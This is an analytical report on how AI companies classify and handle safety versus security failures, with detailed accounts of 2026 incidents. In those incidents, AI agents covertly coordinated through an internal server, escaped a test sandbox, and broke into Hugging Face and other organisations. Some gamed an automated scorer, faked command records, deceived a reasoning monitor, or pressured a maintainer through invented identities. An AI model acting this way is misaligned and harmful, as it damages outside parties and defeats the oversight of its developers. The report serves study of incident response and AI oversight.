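OpenAI's safety programme resembles the flaw bounties in the proposal, but there is no evidence that the proposal prompted it. Evaluators have taken up a related idea more explicitly. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that test AI systems independently, requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws".

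Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception or harm to users' mental health, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. If the developer can't fix the flaw soon, and publicity would help people choose a safer product without helping attackers, Transluce has little reason to wait. The label therefore determines whether the developer can normally expect advance notice.

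Transluce defines a security vulnerability partly by whether a specific technical fix exists, but it also includes universal jailbreaks, which often have no such fix. It probably includes them because of the harm they could cause. That is sensible, but it means that a severe enough behavioural problem can count as a security vulnerability without being any easier to fix.

### Who gets legal protection

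Good-faith security research has more legal protection in the US than research on other AI flaws. The main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, once left researchers at risk of prosecution for testing systems without permission. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer charge people under that law for good-faith security research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue researchers.

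The policy is about security flaws, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

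Copyright law has a similar gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions. Good-faith security researchers already have one, but in October 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research on bias and trustworthiness in generative AI.

The Register acknowledged that the concerns about bias were important, but rejected the exemption because she concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from the AI platforms' own rules, not from the ban on bypassing locks. On that reasoning, neither an exemption nor relabelling the research as security would have helped, since a company could still close the researcher's account. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

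Account bans are a serious obstacle because most people can use the leading models only through the developer's service. A researcher who studies ordinary software can often run a copy at home, but a ban may end a study of a chatbot. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre accused AI companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against penalties such as account suspension. As of February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) had found no major developer offering outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

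HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. It covers AI safety as well as security, so researchers have less need to present a safety finding as a security one. But it applies only to companies that adopt it, and the AI safe harbour field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne. Anthropic has its own safe harbour for people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under the bounty's rules. Those rules exclude jailbreaks, so someone who emails one to Anthropic can't be sure that Anthropic's safe harbour covers them.

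*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research advocacy group Disclose.io, examined ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law. The bills don't create an offence for researchers or make them liable, but they also don't protect good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. Disclose.io worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system.

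Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Under this definition, a tester with permission is not carrying out a cyberattack, but the law does not prevent a developer from treating the tester's request as misuse and blocking it.

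## How do AI companies divide the work between teams?

Large AI developers usually split the work on AI failures between several teams. Security staff protect the company's networks, data and model weights. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intended. A safeguards team, which some companies call trust and safety, builds filters and deals with abusive users. Red teams look for weaknesses in all of this work. A stolen password would normally go to security and a jailbreak to safeguards. But if an agent steals a password without being told to, the case could go to security or alignment, and the choice may depend on what people call the failure.

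AI companies publish safety policies but rarely organisation charts, so outsiders mostly learn about their teams from job adverts, leaked memos and news reports about departures. OpenAI's teams are the best documented, partly because the company has reorganised so often.

### OpenAI's teams since 2023

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and set up three teams instead, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment worked on aligning future systems that are more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed the risks of new models.

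The same month, OpenAI published a trial version of its frontier safety framework, which formally established the Preparedness team and added a Safety Advisory Group (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). The framework covered both people who use a model for hacking and models that act autonomously, so the team's work never belonged entirely to either safety or security.

Few of these arrangements lasted. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. It later disbanded that team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The head of Preparedness left that role in July 2024, and by April 2025 a spokesperson was describing preparedness work as shared among several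 teams. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness to lead the technical side of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Chen explained that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much less time between releases. As far as is publicly known, the merger didn't include the security team.

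There is a good case for putting safety researchers close to the people who train models, because the researchers can then correct a problem during training instead of adding a filter afterwards. The drawback is that one executive at OpenAI is now responsible for both producing new models and finding reasons to delay them. Outsiders can't tell how the company handles that conflict.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

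The two accounts disagree about whether a team still exists but agree that different people lead the work on different subjects. Constantin thought this left no single team with a complete view. That slightly overstates the problem if the leads all report to the same person, although that person may still miss a risk that none of the three reports covers. For example, a model that hacks its developer to change its own training would concern the leads for cybersecurity and self-improvement, the alignment researchers and the security team.

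Many of the people who had run this work also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. When people like these leave, the company loses their knowledge of whom to call, and a new org chart doesn't replace it.

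OpenAI's website also shows how hard it has become to sort work into safety and security. Its *Safety* page gives the category "Security" to a post from 29 October 2026 on how the company detects misaligned models. The category is "Safety" for a post from the same day about the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and for a November post about Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Most researchers would put misalignment under safety and might well put Control Room under security. These categories are weak evidence about who does the work, since a web editor may have picked them.

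### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic divides the work in much the same way as described at the start of this section. It has had separate teams for alignment science, safeguards and security, plus a Frontier Red Team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its February 2026 policy added a public roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Separate goals make it easier to hold each team to account, but they don't specify who should act when a failure involves two of these areas.

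Less is public about Google DeepMind. In August 2024, its AGI Safety and Alignment team had one group for alignment research and another, Frontier Safety, for dangerous capabilities. A separate team worked on the safety of Gemini, Google's main family of models. This division depended as much on how soon the AGI Safety and Alignment team expected a danger as on the kind of danger, and it may have changed since.

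Microsoft's AI red team, by contrast, began as a security group and now tests for social harms as well. Microsoft gave this work to the existing team instead of a new one because the team already knew the products and how to attack them.

At Microsoft, product teams still fix what the red team finds, and the Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes company-wide rules. Because the red team can find both security and safety failures, testers don't have to argue over the label when they find one. The product team may still have that argument, since it has to decide whether a biased image generator is as urgent as a mailbox leak.

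Nobody seems to have published a survey asking staff at these four companies who is responsible for which failures. The interviews with red teamers that Singh and colleagues published in 2025 come closest, but they are about how people practise red teaming. It is therefore hard to say how often a report gets stuck between teams.

### How the frameworks build in the division

A company's frontier safety framework gives a clearer picture of the risks it thinks it must guard against than its team names do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all try to prevent the theft of model weights, harmful use by customers, and misalignment. Their rules for theft and harmful use are much firmer than their rules for misalignment.

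Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, OpenAI checks models against two thresholds, which its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. An appendix to the framework sorts the possible safeguards into those against malicious users, those against a misaligned model, and security controls.

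OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI filed this announcement under both "Safety" and "Security", which seems right because the danger might come from a customer who uses Astra to attack a bank, a thief who steals it, or Astra itself.

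Misalignment has a weaker position in the framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI puts several of the relevant risks in "Research Categories", which cover dangers it doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well. These risks include models that copy themselves, get around safety mechanisms or "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on a test). A High or Critical rating triggers specific duties, but a research category mostly commits OpenAI to further study. This was defensible in 2025, because a threshold isn't much use if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it. It looked less defensible after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline.

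The framework doesn't consistently divide failures by intent, either. Singhal points out that OpenAI treats self-replication as a concern if a model does it "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". He objects that this leaves out the person who gave the instruction. But ignoring intent makes sense for a team trying to stop the copying, because the copies are equally hard to remove in both cases. The person's role matters later, when the company decides whether to close an account or change the training.

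OpenAI has been revising these rules. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its safety and security practices to laws in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls that framework the company's "main security document", though the headline calls it "safety rules".

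In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. If OpenAI makes these guidelines binding, misalignment could hold up a training run as well as a release.

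Anthropic's framework has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with the protections needed for models of a given capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them in time. Each level combined a security standard, mainly against theft of the model's weights, with a deployment standard, mainly against harmful use. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this structure with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

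Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has chapters on recommendations for the industry, the roadmap, risk reports and governance, and provides for outside reviewers. The recommendations cover misalignment. As Singhal notes, Anthropic recommends that developers of models with a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people make a strong argument that the models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. This recommendation doesn't bind any particular company. The risk reports may matter more, because outsiders can use them to check Anthropic's reasoning, except for any parts it redacts.

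Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the division most explicit. It separates "security mitigations" against the theft of model weights from "deployment mitigations" against harmful use. The September 2025 version also covers misaligned models that might stop their operators from directing, changing or shutting them down.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
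|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Security controls, one of three groups of safeguards | Security goals in the roadmap. Versions before 2026 set a security standard for each level. | Security mitigations |
| Harmful use | Safeguards before release at High capability, and during development at Critical | Safeguards goals in the roadmap. Versions before 2026 set a deployment standard for each level. | Deployment mitigations |
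| Misalignment | Mostly research categories, plus a group of safeguards against misaligned models | A recommended argument against catastrophic sabotage | Scenarios in which a model resists its operators |
| Who signs off | Company leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in the 2025 versions | Internal councils, in the February 2025 version |

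Protecting the weights is the part closest to ordinary computer security, but the other protections depend on it. A developer's filters run on its own servers, so anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them, and can also retrain it to stop refusing. A misaligned model that copied its own weights to another computer would also escape the filters. The security team therefore has to guard the weights against both outside thieves and the model itself, which takes somewhat different methods because the model already runs on the developer's servers.

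### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has two oversight bodies that deal with both safety and security. The Safety Advisory Group consists of "internal safety leaders" from different parts of the company. It examines whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and it can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision. The group's leader changes every year, and in April 2025 it was Sandhini Agarwal.

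OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee as a board committee in May 2024. That September, it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with a safety concern, but it depends on others to tell it about problems. The advisory group has more technical knowledge of each model but can only make recommendations.

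Either body can consider a failure without first settling whether it is a safety or a security matter. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would take its review of the Hugging Face break-in to both. The division therefore matters most below them, among the staff who decide whether to pass something on. If an alignment researcher regards an odd message between agents as a curiosity and never tells the security team, the committee can't correct that later.

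OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In September 2026 it began rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). It also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident and who can stop a run (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

### The October 2026 dismissals

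Passing on information can also conflict with keeping it confidential. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company and the researchers have given very different accounts of the reasons for the dismissals.

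OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what the researchers had shared, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

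The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

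Without information that the public doesn't have, an outside evaluator can only repeat what the company has already announced. But the company has good reasons to restrict that information, which might include unpatched flaws or details that would help a competitor. An employee could break a clear rule while doing assigned work, or a company could apply a vague rule strictly to an employee it found inconvenient. To tell which is closer to what happened, outsiders would need to know what the policy said, what each researcher shared and what OpenAI had authorised METR to receive.

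The two accounts also imply that different people should judge the case. OpenAI treated it as a breach of information rules, which a company normally leaves to its internal investigators. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and warned that its statements about the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

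## Who handled the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Both companies initially described this as a security incident. By late August OpenAI was also calling it misalignment and had admitted that some of its staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has given dates for most of its staff's decisions, so readers can check whether the label slowed the response.

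### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and exploit them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They could install software through an internal server called Artifactory, and they learned to use it to leave messages for each other and to get online.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an agent left the first message on 12 May, asking for a file it needed for a training task. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed. The report doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told.

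On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later the agents overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerability and reported it to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July with a rebuilt server.

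By the next day, agents were online again and had set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's public service.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response in early July weren't aware of the message board and didn't see why communication between agents mattered. But the people who responded to the 27 June alert had identified the message board eight days before OpenAI opened its incident. Either the leaders didn't receive this finding, or they received it with no indication that it was important.

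### Two companies investigate the same intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by a system of autonomous AI agents. The company closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also worked with outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions, assuming in both cases that somebody wanted the attack to happen.

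That assumption was wrong, but it probably had little effect on the repairs, because Hugging Face had to close the same holes whoever had used them. It may have made the source harder to find, because a company that thinks it is looking for criminals has little reason to ask AI developers to check their own tests.

OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its agents at first either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across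 the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July in a statement that it filed under "Security" and that called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "a significant security incident". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke instead of safety, saying in the same announcement that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that he also said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

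This is roughly the opposite of what the direction test predicts. Hugging Face's machines were the target, so Delangue, its chief executive, might have been expected to talk about security, and OpenAI, whose model had harmed an outsider, to talk about safety. But Delangue was also arguing for openly available AI, which is his company's business, so his choice of word may be weak evidence of how he would classify the failure. His staff had called it a security incident five days earlier.

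Different professions also took different lessons from the event. On 27 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which describes itself as an "AI security incident report". It was written for corporate security chiefs, hundreds of whom had reviewed it. The same day, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), which treated the event as a failure to control AI and emphasised that the models had acted against their operators' intent.

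### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) also reported. With that model, it finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

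So a measure meant to prevent harm made a security team's job harder, much as Katie Moussouris had warned in the dispute over Fable 5. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, which also avoids sending stolen credentials outside the company.

The same filters hindered the outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. OpenAI also added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access to its models. Such a programme helps organisations that a developer already knows, but a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

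### Separate investigations of the intrusion and the agents

OpenAI split its inquiry into security and safety questions. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check what the agents had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and whether they had affected anyone else. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined why the agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

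The security chapter advises organisations to expect coordinated attacks by many agents without continuous human direction. It recommends using several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, and having a company's own AI agents regularly test for gaps that staff have opened by accident.

The alignment chapter mostly covers what the agents learned in training and how they handled tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

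The division of labour made sense once OpenAI knew what had happened. Network investigators could have found the hole that this agent used, but probably not that the reward had made similar behaviour more likely. Someone reading the agents' reasoning wouldn't necessarily have known which of Hugging Face's credentials still worked.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

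METR also gave a different motive from the one in OpenAI's July statement, which said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they thought the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

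About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. Still, faked records complicate an investigation that depends on logs. METR thinks it unlikely that agents deleted or altered important evidence but couldn't rule it out.

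METR's investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to rely on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the researchers in ways they didn't notice. The researchers also couldn't question the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

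OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted in the report. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

The restriction on scope matters most here. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded what the internal team had seen in May. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore didn't assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted testing on 7 July, and the only account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

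### OpenAI's new rules for responding

OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising such behaviour may take people from several teams, including alignment, safety, security and later-stage model training. OpenAI decided to add a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its account of May and June doesn't mention anyone using that plan.

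The new protocol is supposed to specify which behaviours staff must escalate. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. Specifying behaviours could be more useful than better defining safety or security, because someone who sees agents exchanging messages can report it without first deciding what kind of failure it is.

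The protocol will also name the teams that must take part and the people who can pause a run, isolate a system, contact affected outsiders or approve a restart. Much of this was still planned in August, but OpenAI had already connected some of its monitors to an alert system and aimed to notify security and research staff of worrying activity within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any time of day. If the staff who receive a page can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

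On 27 June the on-call staff apparently thought they needed a reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule requires staff handling a serious alert to have a reason to let the activity continue. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alarm. The June alert was accurate, since the agents were scanning the network, but responders also found an innocent-looking source for it. The rule would have made a difference only if knowing that the activity was part of a test wasn't enough to close the alert.

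### Did the label cause the delay?

The response to the July outage is the best evidence that the security label affected how the incidents were handled. OpenAI's responders treated the event as a compromised server, which it was, and repaired the server competently. But OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new message board on 8 July had trained while agents could use the earlier one. Rebuilding the server wiped the messages but didn't change what the model had learned. If alignment researchers had joined the response on 5 July, they might have asked why the agents were communicating at all and might have objected to restarting the tests two days later.

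OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its blog post says weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. The post also says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

The response to the 27 June alert is harder to blame on a split between safety and security. A security tool raised the alert and the responders found the message board, but treating the activity as a security matter didn't make them stop the test. The label "test" may have mattered more. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so tracing suspicious activity to such a test could easily seem to explain it. This is only a plausible reading, because OpenAI hasn't said why the staff gave the advice they did.

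OpenAI had also disabled safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The missing safeguards are therefore a good explanation of why the agents attacked, but not of why people who had already seen the agents misbehave didn't act sooner.

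The lack of monitoring explains more of the delay after 7 July. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, after improving the monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The lack of monitoring doesn't explain the delay in May and June, because people had already noticed the activity without it.

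The behaviour was also new. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking another organisation without authorisation. Staff who had never seen a message board lead to an attack had less reason to worry about one. Novelty is a weaker excuse for the response in July, when responders found a server with signs of an administrator-level break-in, a problem that any security team would recognise. The effect of novelty is also hard to separate from the effect of the label, because if a company has no category for agents that secretly cooperate, staff who see this happen may not know whom to tell.

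On this evidence, the label probably contributed to the delay in early July and may have done so in late May. It probably didn't decide what happened on 27 June. It had little to do with the eight days between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's 19 July alert, when the main problem was that nobody at OpenAI was watching. Even perfect categories would not have fixed OpenAI's sandbox (an isolated test environment), which its models could get out of.

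In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), some outside experts attributed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mainly to preventable weaknesses in the sandboxes, the test environments that people had built. Cybersecurity researchers in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) likewise thought that companies should do more to secure the sandbox when they remove safeguards for a test. After METR's report, however, Axios reported researchers saying that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These views are compatible, because tighter sandboxes might well have stopped these break-ins without making the models less likely to attempt them.

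### Anthropic changes its description

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but it was online because of a misconfiguration.

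Anthropic at first described the incidents as "closer to operational failures". It said Claude had "treated the real systems it found as pieces of the exercise", as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. On that account, the test set-up was the main thing to fix.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that description and classified the incidents as misalignment. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now thought Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that its targets were real ("biased reasoning") and had been willing to risk harm to finish its task ("recklessness").

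In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of harmful code on PyPI, a public site for sharing Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript with different evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

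A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A misconfiguration can explain how the model reached the company, but not why it hardly questioned whether it had permission to attack.

The new description changed the remedies. Anthropic could deal with an operational failure by isolating its tests properly and setting stricter requirements for partners. Once it described the problem as misalignment, it also added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness and expanded its alignment training. The first label didn't stop the company from investigating further, and Anthropic seems to have changed the label because of the evidence. It could have avoided the reversal, though, by saying in July that it didn't yet know what Claude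 had believed.

Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in, from January, during the alignment inquiry. It was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's original search had missed and that the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious as the first four.

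Anthropic also gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

An Anthropic finding casts some doubt on OpenAI's confidence in monitoring. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5's written claim that it was in a simulation was so persuasive that the monitor accepted it. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

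### AISI stops its tests within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

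The agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic, so the agent hadn't escaped from anything.

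AISI responded quickly once it knew about the activity, but the activity had started on 25 July. It had general security monitoring but no real-time monitoring of the test. It admitted that it hadn't reconsidered its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Security alerts led responders at both OpenAI and AISI to a hacking test, but OpenAI let its test continue on 27 June, while AISI shut everything down. The security label doesn't explain the difference, because both cases began with a security alert. AISI's staff had found an attack on strangers, whereas OpenAI's responders had apparently seen only activity inside the company's own systems. AISI also had the advantage of acting a week after OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in.

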